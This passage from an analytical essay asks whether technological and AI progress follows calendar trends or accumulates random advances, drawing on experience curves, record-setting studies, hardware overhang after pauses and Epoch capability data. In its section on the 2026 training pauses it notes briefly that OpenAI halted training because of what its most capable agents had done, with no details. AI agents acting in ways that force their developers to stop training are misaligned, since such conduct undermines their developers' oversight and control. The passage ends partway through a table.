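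Solar power illustrates the difference. By 2009, its cost in their data had risen above the trend line because materials had become more expensive. Their forecast put the cost back on the line the following year, as if the increase would have no lasting effect. The forecast was right about the direction, because the shortage of refined silicon ended and panel prices fell sharply. A forecaster who knew that a shortage had caused the increase had good reason to expect prices to fall.

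Over many technologies, however, Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts starting from the latest cost were more accurate on average than forecasts from a fitted line, especially at short horizons. The latest cost therefore contains information that the fitted line leaves out. But the latest cost would also be most useful at short horizons if surprises faded slowly, so this comparison, like the forecast errors, doesn't show whether surprises are permanent or fade slowly.

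Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels starting from $0.82 a watt in 2013. Their forecast decline of 10% a year gives about 30 cents in 2023, with a roughly two-thirds chance of a price between 15 and 62 cents. The 2023 price in Baumgärtner and Farmer was about 23 cents in the same dollars. The forecast did well, but its range was so wide that the result barely favours this model over others.

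### Production instead of time

Technology costs may depend on production experience rather than on the date. In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage with each doubling of *cumulative production*, the total number made so far. This relation is called an experience curve or Wright's law. For solar panels, each doubling has cut the cost by about 23%, and cumulative production has doubled roughly every 2.2 years.

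If costs returned to the experience curve after a surprise, progress would follow a trend after all, with production in place of the date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, examined this for 51 technologies, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's set. Informal checks generally suggested that costs do not return to the curve, though short series make such checks unreliable here too. The authors preferred a model of yearly changes:

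change in log cost = *ω* × change in log cumulative production + surprise

where *ω* (omega) sets how strongly costs respond to production. In this model, surprises accumulate as they do in a random walk. Lafond and colleagues also allowed part of one year's surprise to carry over into the next. The average carry-over was 0.19, compared with 0.23 when they used only the date. A value of about 0.4 matched the forecast errors better, but it changed with the window and the horizon, which suggests that something is missing from this model as well. Accounting for production thus removes very little of the apparent momentum.

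Forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on the date, even though Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve the actual future production, which no real forecaster would know. Production usually grew at a steady rate, and adding it up over the years smooths out most of the fluctuations, so a straight line in time is almost a straight line in cumulative production. For example, if yearly production grows by 10% on average with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the growth of the cumulative total has a standard deviation of only about two percentage points.

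Nagy and colleagues reached a similar result. They concluded that only data from technologies whose production departs from exponential growth could distinguish a trend in time from Wright's law, and their database contained too few of these technologies. Baumgärtner and Farmer still regard the question as open. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if past trends in time continue, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law in plausible scenarios where deployment slows.

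Experience curves also attribute the whole decline in cost to production. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) objects that several mechanisms can lower costs and may affect different components. If some of the decline would have happened regardless of production, the estimated effect of production is too large. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) credits William Nordhaus with identifying this bias.

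Causation may also run from cost to production. A lucky fall in price attracts buyers, and manufacturers who produce more may learn to lower the cost further. The original surprise would then last and lead to more gains. This is one way to get a positive *θ* that is not an artefact of averaging.

### One producer's luck and the common level

The price of solar panels is an average over many factories, so one factory's luck largely cancels out. But an AI system's score includes whatever was peculiar to that system, and under the trend model, that part should disappear. So even if every surprise in an industry's average cost lasted in full, much of one system's lead could still be temporary.

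Baumgärtner and Farmer studied the cost of building a solar plant, excluding the panels. They modeled the world average separately from each country's deviation from it. About 85% of a country's deviation remained after a year, so half was gone in a little over four years. For the world average, they used Farmer and Lafond's random walk, in which surprises last. They did not retest that choice, because a single world series is too short.

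A country can lose its lead over the average because its own costs rise back towards the old trend, or because other countries copy its methods and catch up. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider learning between countries a plausible explanation, in which case the leader loses its advantage but the cost reductions last. Comparisons between AI companies are ambiguous in the same way. If rivals match an exceptional model within a year, its lead was temporary, but the advance in AI capabilities may be permanent.

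Costs within the same industry can also behave differently. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper each year from 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall over almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer model the world average of those other costs as returning to a constant level, with about half of any deviation remaining after a year.

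## Whether advances come in clusters: evidence from records

Yearly costs can show whether surprises last, but each figure combines many advances. Lists of records show each advance separately, so researchers can check whether one advance changes the odds of the next. In the random-advance model, it doesn't. If advances come in clusters, a forecaster should expect more of them soon after one occurs and fewer after a long period without any.

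### Records counted by attempt

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, assembled the largest collection of records so far, with 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. The tasks come from nine sources, including superconducting materials, protein structures, programming contests, Formula 1 racing and laboratory experiments in which people improve a wheel. The AI data come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. They include 10,439 solutions to 385 tasks, or about 27 per task, compared with 2,800 per competition on the data-science platform Kaggle.

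For each task, Yin and Wang put the solutions in order and marked every one that beat all earlier ones. They found three patterns in all nine datasets.

First, waits for the next record are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very long waits are much more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. If that chance were 10%, a wait of 100 attempts would be about 13,000 times less likely than a wait of ten. In the data, the probability of a wait falls roughly as a power of its length, with an exponent between 2 and 3. At an exponent of 2, a wait of 100 attempts is only 100 times less likely than a wait of ten. Most attempts therefore fall in a few long stretches without a record.

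The second pattern is that records accumulate faster than they would if all attempts were equally good on average, but more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. In the first case, the number of records would grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts, from about five after 100 attempts to about ten after 10,000. In the second, it would grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

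Finally, the longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be. The number of records also varies between tasks far more than it would if records were independent. In that case, the variance of that number couldn't exceed its average, so the relative differences between tasks would shrink as records accumulated. Instead, the variance grows roughly with the square of the average, so the relative differences persist.

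The time since the last record and the time until the next one are two parts of the same gap, so a correlation between them shows that the chance of a record falls as the gap goes on. Yin and Wang describe this correlation as bursts leading to more bursts and stalls to more stalls, but it doesn't show that short gaps tend to follow other short gaps.

### Radical and incremental steps

Yin and Wang propose a model to explain these patterns. Each solution has a very large number of components, and its score is a weighted sum of the components' scores. An innovator can take a radical step, which replaces every component with a new random version, or an incremental step, which starts from the best existing solution and replaces a single component. When taking incremental steps, the innovator keeps working on one component until a new version beats the old one, and then moves on to the next.

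Some components start out mediocre, so the first few tries improve them and records follow in quick succession. Others happen to start out excellent, and hundreds of tries fail to improve them. If the starting version and each new one are equally likely to be the best, the chance that *w* tries all fail to improve a component is 1/(*w* + 1). Half of all components therefore improve on the first try, and one in a hundred is still unimproved after 99. A long run of failures suggests that the current version is hard to improve, so the expected wait for the next record grows.

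With both kinds of step, the chance that the next record takes at least *w* more attempts is approximately

*n*/(*n* + *w*) × *Q*/(*Q* + *w*)

where *n* is the total number of attempts so far and *Q* is the number since the last record. The first factor is the chance that no radical step sets a record, and the second is the same for incremental steps. After 1,000 attempts, if the last record came ten attempts ago, there is an even chance of another within the next ten. If it came 100 attempts ago, an even chance takes 84.

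The number of records then grows roughly as *n*/ln *n*, so increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 produces about fifty times as many records. The main predictions don't depend on the share of radical steps and hold even if every step is incremental. In that case, each gap depends only on its own component, and successive gaps are independent. All three patterns are therefore compatible with independent gaps if the gaps vary enough in length.

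The model also resembles the random-advance model in that incremental steps build on the record and its gains last. Yin and Wang tested this part of the model using a series of programming contests. Early contests showed everyone's solutions from the start, while later ones hid them for the first two days. Over the same interval, contests produced about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were visible as when they were hidden. Under the trend model, hiding the best solution should make no difference.

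In closed data-science competitions, the current record holder kept a nearly constant chance of setting another record, while everyone else's chance fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. This fits the idea that access to the best solution helps, but record holders may just be better competitors. Where contestants can copy the leader's program, they can set many records with tiny changes, so more records need not mean more total progress. Yin and Wang expect openness to speed up records in AI too, but they did not test this on AI developers.

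### Differences between tasks, and between attempts and days

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce much of the third pattern, even if records don't cluster within any task. Suppose records arrive completely at random within each task, once every ten attempts on average in half the tasks and once every hundred in the other half. A task that has already gone a long time without a record is probably one of the slow ones, so the remaining wait is also likely to be long. Across all tasks, the correlation between the wait so far and the remaining wait is 0.29. The variance in the number of records also grows with the square of the average, as it does in the data.

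Constant differences between tasks can't explain why records become rarer, but Yin and Wang's choice to count attempts rather than days can. Suppose records arrive at random, averaging four a year, while the number of attempts rises from 10 in the first year to 20 in the second, 30 in the third and so on. After ten years there have been 550 attempts and about 40 records, and after twenty years 2,100 attempts and about 80 records. The average number of records per year stays the same, but the number of attempts nearly quadruples while the number of records doubles. Relative to attempts, records grow more slowly than proportionally but much faster than logarithmically.

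These waits are counted in attempts, so a forecaster can't use them directly to predict a date. If a field goes from 50 attempts a year to 500, a wait of 100 attempts shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. In AI, it is also unclear what counts as an attempt, because Papers with Code listed results that researchers had chosen to publish, and most failed experiments never appeared there.

### Electronic components, year by year

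M'Hamdi and Jeong used calendar years, which suits a forecaster better. For a detailed analysis, they hand-picked 29 attributes of electronic components and looked for *episodes*, runs of consecutive years that each contain an advance. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the minimum size of an advance from half to three times their usual cut-off.

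M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 73 three-year windows that begin with an advance. On average, 79.3% of the total gain in a window came in the first year. They describe both figures as evidence that progress is concentrated in short episodes, but acknowledge that to establish a mechanism of long pauses and sudden change, they would need to compare it with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

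A simple version of that comparison is possible. Suppose each year has the same chance *p* of an advance, regardless of what happened before. An advance is then followed by another the next year with probability *p*, so a share 1 − *p* of episodes lasts one year. If other years bring no gain at all, the first gain's average share of the three-year total is

1 − *p* + *p*²/3

The 63 episodes contain at least 77 advances. For the same attributes, M'Hamdi and Jeong count 494 years without an advance, so *p* is roughly 14%.

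| Statistic | Observed | Independent advances, *p* = 14% | Equal gains every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes lasting one year | 77.8% | 86% | None |
| First gain's share of three years | 79.3% | 87% | 33% |

The data clearly rule out equal yearly gains. Independent advances would be even more concentrated than the observed ones. Each window begins with an advance by construction, and the two years after it are ordinary years, most of which contain no advance. Chance alone would therefore produce a high share for the first gain.

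Both observed figures match a *p* of about 22%, so a second advance seems to have followed the first somewhat more often than independence predicts. This is weak evidence of clustering, because with 63 episodes, chance typically moves the share of one-year episodes by about four percentage points. Differences between attributes also lower that share. If half of the attributes had a 6% chance of an advance each year and the other half had a 22% chance, only 82% of episodes would last one year. In the three-year windows, improvements too small to count as advances also add to the later gains.

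Still, the difference is the opposite of what the trend model predicts. If ordinary products had to catch up with an outlier, a second advance would be less likely right after the first. However, M'Hamdi and Jeong's frontier is a 99th percentile, so a single exceptional product in a large category barely moves it. Such data may not show the pauses that follow one lucky product.

### Time since the last advance

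For a broader test, M'Hamdi and Jeong used 204 attributes with 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations. They estimated that each additional year since the last advance lowered the odds of another by about 9%, which agrees with Yin and Wang's finding that long waits tend to continue.

To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the years of each attribute's advances, keeping the number of advances the same. A result as extreme as the real one had a 4.8% probability under this shuffle. When they shuffled the advances only within eight-year blocks, which preserves slow changes in how common advances are, the probability rose to 71.6%. The apparent effect of waiting therefore probably reflects periods with more or fewer advances rather than an effect of one advance on the next.

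If advances were common in one decade and rare in the next, the first decade would have many short gaps between them and the second would have long ones. A forecaster who had just seen an advance would then have evidence that the field was in a productive period, even if that advance did nothing to cause others.

M'Hamdi and Jeong ran four tests of the timing of records, including one of whether the length of one gap between records is related to the length of the next. After allowing for the number of tests, only the result for how much gaps vary within each attribute differed from random placement over the whole period. No result differed from random placement within eight-year blocks. The test of successive gaps had only 43 pairs, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.4 but not a much weaker one.

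The comparison of sizes was also inconclusive. When the first gain was larger, the following two years tended to make up a slightly smaller share of the total gain (correlation −0.153, p = 0.197). Independent gains would also produce a slightly negative correlation, because a larger first gain raises the total and so lowers the later gains' share. The result gives no reason to think that large advances exhaust a field or speed it up.

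M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast which attributes would advance in a given year. Adding twenty measures of the product range and of competition between manufacturers to four measures of the frontier's own history made the forecasts worse. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at 20–30%, advances occurred 10.7% of the time, about the overall rate of 11%. Advances were thus random in the practical sense that nothing in these catalogs was useful for predicting them, though buyers' needs or companies' development plans might have been.

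### Records that shrink

None of this shows whether advances keep the same average size. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied that question in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, starting with speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedruns have much longer histories than AI benchmarks. The speedrun data contain 1,731 records in 25 categories, each with at least 50, while the machine-learning benchmark with the most progress had only 13 improvements.

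They modeled the size of an improvement as

log(size) = *α* + *β* log(*t*) + *ε*

where *t* is the number of the record, *ε* is random scatter, and *β* sets how quickly improvements shrink. For speedruns, size means the proportional reduction in time, on a logarithmic scale. Over the first 50 records, *β* averaged −0.93, so the typical improvement halves when the number of earlier records doubles.

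Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured each one by the change in the log odds of an error. Going from an error rate of 20% to 11%, for example, halves the odds. They estimated *β* at −0.57, with a standard error of 0.06, so doubling the number of records reduces the typical improvement by about a third. The thirteenth improvement is typically less than a quarter the size of the first.

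The shrinking improvements contradict both the random-advance model, in which the size of an advance is unrelated to how much progress came before, and the simple trend model, in which the average size stays constant after the first few records. A limited stock of ideas, with the largest found first, would explain the pattern better. But the result applies to progress on one benchmark at a time. Researchers move on to harder benchmarks as old ones become easy, so improvements could shrink on every benchmark while AI as a whole keeps advancing at the same pace.

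Improvements vary widely around this pattern. Among those with the same record number, the middle 95% differ in size by a factor of up to about 54. Roughly one improvement in fifty is more than seven times the typical size for its record number. A forecaster therefore can't predict much about the size of the next advance from its record number.

| Forecast | Error of Erdil and Sevilla's model | Error when predicting no change |
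|---|---|---|
| Speedruns, next record | 3.20% | 3.33% |
| Speedruns, eight weeks ahead | 3.17% | 3.99% |
| Machine learning, next record | 16.93% | 24.04% |

These errors give extra weight to large misses. A forecast of "no change" is easy to beat for the next record, since a record is by definition an improvement. Forecasting eight weeks ahead is a fairer test, because a new record might not arrive in that time. On that test, the model reduced the error by about a fifth. To forecast the date, Erdil and Sevilla also had to simulate the gaps between records.

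A more demanding alternative is to predict that the next improvement will resemble recent ones. For speedruns, a weighted average of past improvements had an error of 3.32%, even though the weights were chosen with hindsight. The difference from 3.20% was not statistically significant. The machine learning series were too short for this comparison.

The speedrun value of −0.93 is close to −1, which repeated random attempts would produce if the logarithms of their times followed a Gumbel distribution. But if players made such attempts at a constant rate without getting better, each gap between records would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before, because each new record is harder to beat. A record that 10% of attempts would beat takes ten attempts to beat on average, and the next record takes longer. If the first gap lasted a month, the tenth would last more than 600 years.

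In both datasets, the actual gaps between records stayed about the same or grew slowly. Either the attempts got better, or people made many more of them. The economist Charles Jones has proposed a version of the second explanation, in which every new idea doubles the number of possible combinations to try. Erdil and Sevilla object that anyone free to choose both the number of attempts and the distribution of their quality can fit almost any series of records.

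Erdil and Sevilla's model assumes that the scatter in one improvement is unrelated to the scatter in the next, so an unusually large improvement doesn't make later ones smaller, and the extra gain is permanent. They did not test this assumption separately. A few speedrun categories seem to violate it, because slow progress suddenly became fast and stayed fast for a while, as might happen when players discover a new route. No category showed more than one such change, which was too few for them to model.

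### Jumps in many technologies

Another way to look for clusters is to study very large advances. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends to catalog discontinuities. It counts an advance as a discontinuity if it brings at least ten years of progress at the previous rate all at once. It calls a discontinuity large if it brings at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

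The group found 88 discontinuities, which came from 63 events because one event can affect several measures. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, for example, produced roughly two thousand years of progress in the speed of sending a message. Neither of the two AI cases contained a discontinuity. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was AlexNet, the image-recognition system that won a well-known competition in 2012.

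If discontinuities came independently and were equally common in every trend, the share of trends with none would determine the expected number with more than one. The table compares that expected number with the number in the catalog.

| Discontinuities | Trends with at least one | Of these, share with more than one | Share expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 70% | 33% |
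| Large | 39% | 67% | 23% |
| Robust | 42% | 25% | 25% |
| Robust and large | 32% | 17% | 18% |

The full set of discontinuities looks strongly clustered, but the robust ones are distributed almost exactly as independent events would be. Much of the apparent clustering seems to come from the trend assumed for each measure. The tonnage and displacement of Royal Navy ships show seventeen discontinuities if the expected growth is linear or exponential, but none if it is faster than exponential. When the assumed curve is too flat, one ship after another appears to be ahead of the trend.

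The match for robust discontinuities is weaker evidence than it looks, because only four trends had more than one. The trend is also harder to identify after a first jump, so a second jump soon afterwards is less likely to count as robust. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the overall frequency it found is an upper bound on how often jumps occur in general.

Some cases look like clusters. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had one discontinuity in 1941 and then three in 1986 and 1987. The average pace of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Researchers had discovered a new family of materials and quickly found better members of it. Airspeed records also rose faster after their one discontinuity, in 1956. In both cases, the trend model would instead predict a pause until ordinary progress caught up with the outlier.

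The group's data also include the delay between each discontinuity and the previous data point. These delays cannot show whether large advances follow long waits, because the list leaves out the ordinary advances needed for comparison.

Economists have asked a similar question about innovations across the whole economy. Joseph Schumpeter argued that major innovations come in clusters, and some later economists used this to explain long waves of growth. In *Breaking the Waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) combined earlier lists of basic innovations and tested whether the number per year was consistent with random arrival. They found only the weakest form of clustering, in which the yearly numbers vary more than they would if innovations arrived independently at a steadily changing rate. They concluded that supporters of the long-wave theory had claimed more than the evidence supported.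 This extra variation can arise when some periods are more productive than others, as in M'Hamdi and Jeong's data, even if no innovation leads to another.

### The comparison still missing

These studies test different parts of independence, and a result for one part says little about the others.

| Study | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | Whether the chance of a record changes during a gap, counted in attempts | The sizes of records, and gaps in calendar time |
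| M'Hamdi and Jeong | The same in years, whether successive gaps are related, and first gains against later ones | The size of an advance against the full gap after it |
| Erdil and Sevilla | Size against the number of earlier records | Size against the gap before or after, and against the previous size |
| AI Impacts | Whether some trends have more jumps than independence predicts | Whether a jump changes the wait for the next advance |
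| Silverberg and Verspagen | Whether innovations per year vary more than random arrival predicts | The sizes of innovations |

Comparing the size of each advance with the gap after it is the best way to tell a trend from random advances, but none of the five studies reports this comparison. M'Hamdi and Jeong's data could allow it for electronic components. For 21 attributes, the data include at least two complete gaps, 64 in total, and the size of the advance before each one. Comparing gaps only within the same attribute would keep fast-moving technologies from distorting the result. The 64 gaps would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.4, and the trend model gives 0.63 in the running example. Yearly data and a frontier that ignores single products would weaken the correlation. Finding no correlation would therefore be evidence against a trend in the general level of products, but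 weaker evidence about one system's luck.

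## Whether lost time is made up after a pause

The wait after an advance is hard to interpret, because the technology itself may have caused it. Ordinary systems may be catching up with an outlier, or researchers may have run into a difficult problem. A pause imposed from outside, such as by a war or a law, tests the two models more cleanly, because its timing has little to do with how good the latest system was.

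Suppose a ban stops all work for two years when the trend line is at 64. In the random-advance model, nobody makes an advance during the ban, so the field restarts at 64 and reaches 4,096 eight years after the ban began instead of six. If quality follows a trend in time, the first systems after the ban score about 256, and the field still reaches 4,096 six years after the ban began.

Since the date only stands in for growing inputs, the result should depend on which inputs keep growing. If computing power supplies half of the drift and grows as usual during the ban, the first new systems score about 128, and the field has lost one year instead of two. In general, a pause of *L* years costs

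(1 − *s*) × *L*

years, where *s* is the share of the drift that comes from inputs the pause doesn't touch. The random-advance model has an *s* of 0 and a pure calendar trend has an *s* of 1.

Zach Stein-Perlman described the same two extremes for a single AI company in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), and thought the truth lay in between. He doubted a full recovery partly because companies learn from each training run. A very large run would go better if the company had done one a tenth as large the year before, which a company that had been waiting would not have done.

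The question matters for AI policy because of *hardware overhang*, the unused computing power that would build up during a pause. If governments banned AI progress for five years while chips kept improving, companies could train much larger systems as soon as the ban ended. Capability might jump back to its old trend, leaving safety researchers and everyone else little time to adjust to each new level. Some people conclude that steady progress would be safer than a pause.

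### Several hundred graphs

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for precedents in two sources. These were the 21 case studies from the group's catalogue of discontinuities and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most with both costs and production over time. He looked at several hundred graphs in total.

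He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the earlier trend. When he found something similar, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

He found one partial match, the land speed record. Many other graphs had no clear trend, and many had pauses followed by similar or slower growth. The rare discontinuities tended to follow accelerating growth rather than a pause.

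### Land speed records

In August 1939, John Cobb set a land speed record of 369 miles per hour in a car with two aircraft piston engines. World War II then stopped further attempts. Cobb raised the record to 394 in 1947, and it barely changed until 1963, when Craig Breedlove reached 407 in a car with a jet engine. Over the next two years, Breedlove and his rivals raised it to about 600.

Jet engines, the important input, kept improving while the land speed record stood still. Engineers developed them for aircraft during the war, but according to Heninger, private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that growth in the airspeed record rose from 16 mph a year to 129 mph a year in 1956.

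The table compares the land speed record with a straight line fitted to the records from 1922 to 1939, which rose by about 14 mph a year. Where speeds exist for both the mile and the kilometre, the table uses their average.

| Year | Record (mph) | Pre-war line (mph) | Shortfall in years of pre-war progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 369 | 359 | None |
| 1947 | 394 | 471 | 6 |
| 1963 | 407 | 692 | 20 |
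| 1965 | 597 | 724 | 9 |
| 1970 | 626 | 792 | 12 |
| 1997 | 762 | 1,168 | 29 |

The jet cars made up more than half of their shortfall from the straight line fitted to pre-war records in just over two years, then fell behind again. The recovery is much smaller on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential fitted to the same records reaches about 1,800 mph by late 1965 and the jet cars closed less than a fifth of the gap to it. How much lost time drivers recovered therefore depends on which trend they would have followed without the pause, and they might have followed neither. Even the straight line predicts that a car would break the sound barrier in about 1968, but none did until 1997.

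Another explanation for the spurt is that jet propulsion was a new design with a lot of room for improvement, and several teams were competing to improve it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts progress at 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car and 164 mph a year just after it, but the first jet car was not unusually far ahead of the old record. A new family of designs that people quickly improve would produce the same pattern without any earlier pause, as the new superconductors did in 1986 and 1987.

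The war didn't cause the whole pause either, since 18 of the 24 years came after it. The sport's rules may have played a part, because they required the engine to drive the wheels, which a jet engine does not do. The governing bodies didn't change this until December 1964. Money was also short. Heninger noted that the record has little economic or military value, and suspected that somebody would have built a jet car sooner if more had been at stake.

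An earlier pause in the same series looks more like the random-advance model. The record rose by about 12 mph a year from 1898 to 1906, did not change until 1922, and then rose by about 14 mph a year, roughly the old pace. Drivers never made up the sixteen lost years. However, the First World War accounts for only part of that pause.

### Pauses from within the technology

Optical fibre fits the pattern better than land speed does. Engineers measure its progress by multiplying the data a cable carries per second by the distance it can carry it. This figure followed a clear trend, stalled, rose quickly back to the old line and stayed on it for at least another decade. The stall came from the technology itself, however, not from an outside interruption. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger gain.

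Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods. The record collision energy followed three S-shaped curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Growth slowed as physicists got smaller gains from existing designs, and sped up when they introduced new ones.

Heninger set both cases aside because they don't show what happens after a ban, but they are still slightly relevant to the choice between the two models. In the random-advance model, a long wait doesn't make the next advance larger, yet in fibre a large gain followed a long wait. This is probably because work on the three changes continued during the wait but didn't raise the frontier until all three were ready, much like physicists' work towards the first atomic bomb. This single case can't show that the pattern is common, because Heninger picked it out of hundreds for fitting the pattern.

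### Why catching up may be rare

Heninger concluded that technologies do not typically catch up after a pause with an external cause. He still considered hardware overhang a plausible danger for AI, but thought it more likely that progress would resume at a similar or slower rate, if the pause ended at all. He called his explanations speculative.

One explanation is political. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the coalition that won it still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry has lost money and influence. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A year later, the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. If this is why fields rarely catch up, past cases don't show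 whether a field would catch up after a pause that ended completely.

His other explanations bear directly on *s*. New technologies depend on investors and staff who expect great things from them, and a ban lowers those expectations. Investors may return quickly, but people who have chosen other careers return slowly. Demand for the input may also fall. The halt in car speed records didn't slow jet engine development because record-breaking cars use hardly any of the world's jet engines, but AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. If a two-year ban reduced the growth of computing by 40% in the earlier example, the field would recover 0.6 of a year instead of a full year.

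*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that some of the work must be done in sequence. Chip factories, software for large training runs and experienced teams each take time to build, and a field that neglects all of them during a pause faces several bottlenecks afterwards. The essay accepts that a sharp jump would be less surprising if the pause held back only one input and the others grew as usual.

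### Objections and the naval treaty

Several readers thought that Heninger's cases supported the opposite conclusion. One pointed out that an overhang doesn't require a full recovery, because growth after a pause can be dangerously fast even if the field never returns to its old trend. By that definition, land speed is an example.

Another reader, commenting at AI Impacts, thought AI might differ from most technologies. A pause stops progress that depends on research into the technology itself, but if AI depends mainly on computing power, its main input would keep getting cheaper during a pause. A critic of the overhang essay argued that a ban on only the largest training runs would leave most research and chip-making in place, and guessed that it would produce about 90% of the feared overhang.

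The most detailed counterexample was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped the major powers from building new battleship fleets until it lapsed at the end of 1936. One commenter estimated that American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Aircraft had improved greatly while the treaty was in force, so each new carrier was far more useful than an earlier one would have been.

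Heninger looked into this using tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show catching up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval blogger then convinced him that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also doubted that tonnage measures technology at all, since it depends mostly on how much a country decides to spend. The United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan with or without a treaty.

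The treaty is also an imperfect example of a pause. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on arms control, describes how it shifted competition to heavy cruisers and submarines, which it did not limit. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that American politics had already turned toward such limits. If so, American building would have slowed even without the treaty, and the earlier trend is the wrong baseline.

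Other cases lack the necessary data. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while production continued abroad and industry improved generally. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. People drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost, but the ban ended during the Great Depression. For nuclear power, he extrapolated from the fall in construction costs between 1963 and 1966. He noted that even advocates of deregulation hope for a tenfold reduction, far less than the millionfold reduction implied by the earlier trend. But three years of data provide very little evidence of where costs would have been six decades later.

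### What the search says about the two models

Heninger searched graphs for a shape and then looked for its cause. A test of the models would instead start from a list of pauses with outside causes and count how many technologies caught up afterward. He didn't report how many of the pauses in his graphs had outside causes, and the strength of his evidence depends on that number. If there were twenty and none led to a recovery, the true share of technologies that catch up is probably below 14% (the 95% upper limit). If there were only five, again with no recoveries, the limit would be 45%.

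If lost time is not made up after a pause, that counts against a trend tied to the calendar alone. But it fits a model of accumulating random advances, and it also fits a trend tied to inputs if the pause drove away money and staff. To tell these two apart, a researcher would need to know how inputs grew during each pause, and Heninger's graphs mostly show only the results. A full recovery after a pause with an outside cause would be more informative, because the random-advance model would produce one only by luck.

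Evidence from pauses also can't establish what happens after a single system gets ahead by luck. A field could permanently lose two years to a ban and still have outliers whose lead soon fades.

### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted some of their own training in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks. It had also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again stopped training its latest models and would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

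Pauses of a few weeks are too short to test the models. In the running example, two weeks of progress is 0.04 of a doubling, while individual systems typically fall half a doubling from the line. Even a forecaster who knew the old line exactly would need about 1,300 later systems to detect the lost two weeks with 80% reliability. On Anthropic's capability index, two weeks of progress at the company's earlier pace is half a point, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 differed by almost five points in their distance from the trend line.

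For a six-month pause, the same calculation gives eight systems, or two years of releases. That estimate is optimistic, because in the random-advance model with six advances a year, chance typically moves the frontier by 0.8 of a doubling in two years, which is more than the half doubling that the pause would remove.

The timing of the 2026 pauses is another problem. OpenAI stopped because of what its most capable agents had done, so its pauses were more likely to come soon after an unusually strong system, when the trend model predicts a quiet period anyway. Its rivals were also free to keep working, so if OpenAI's next models return to its earlier trend line, the company may have made up the time with its own growing inputs or learned from competitors that never stopped.

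## What the AI data show

Comparing the size of each advance with the time until the next one is the best test of whether progress follows a trend or comes from random advances, and it can be done for AI on a small scale. Epoch AI has listed the models that led its Capabilities Index (ECI) between March 2023 and June 2026. The list has dates, unlike Yin and Wang's data on AI tasks, which count attempts. ECI scores already work like logarithms, so the size of an advance is the difference between two scores.

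### Sixteen records since GPT-4

Epoch counted 17 leaders after GPT-4. Merging releases from the same day leaves 16 advances.

| Model | Release | Size in points | Days since last record | Days until next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 1.04 | 352 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 0.71 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.21 | 34 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 1.22 | 38 | 84 |
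| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 6.56 | 84 | 96 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 6.18 | 96 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 2.18 | 98 | 22 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2.18 | 22 | 55 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 0.94 | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1.96 | 58 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 0.48 | 61 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 2.95 | 42 | 23 |
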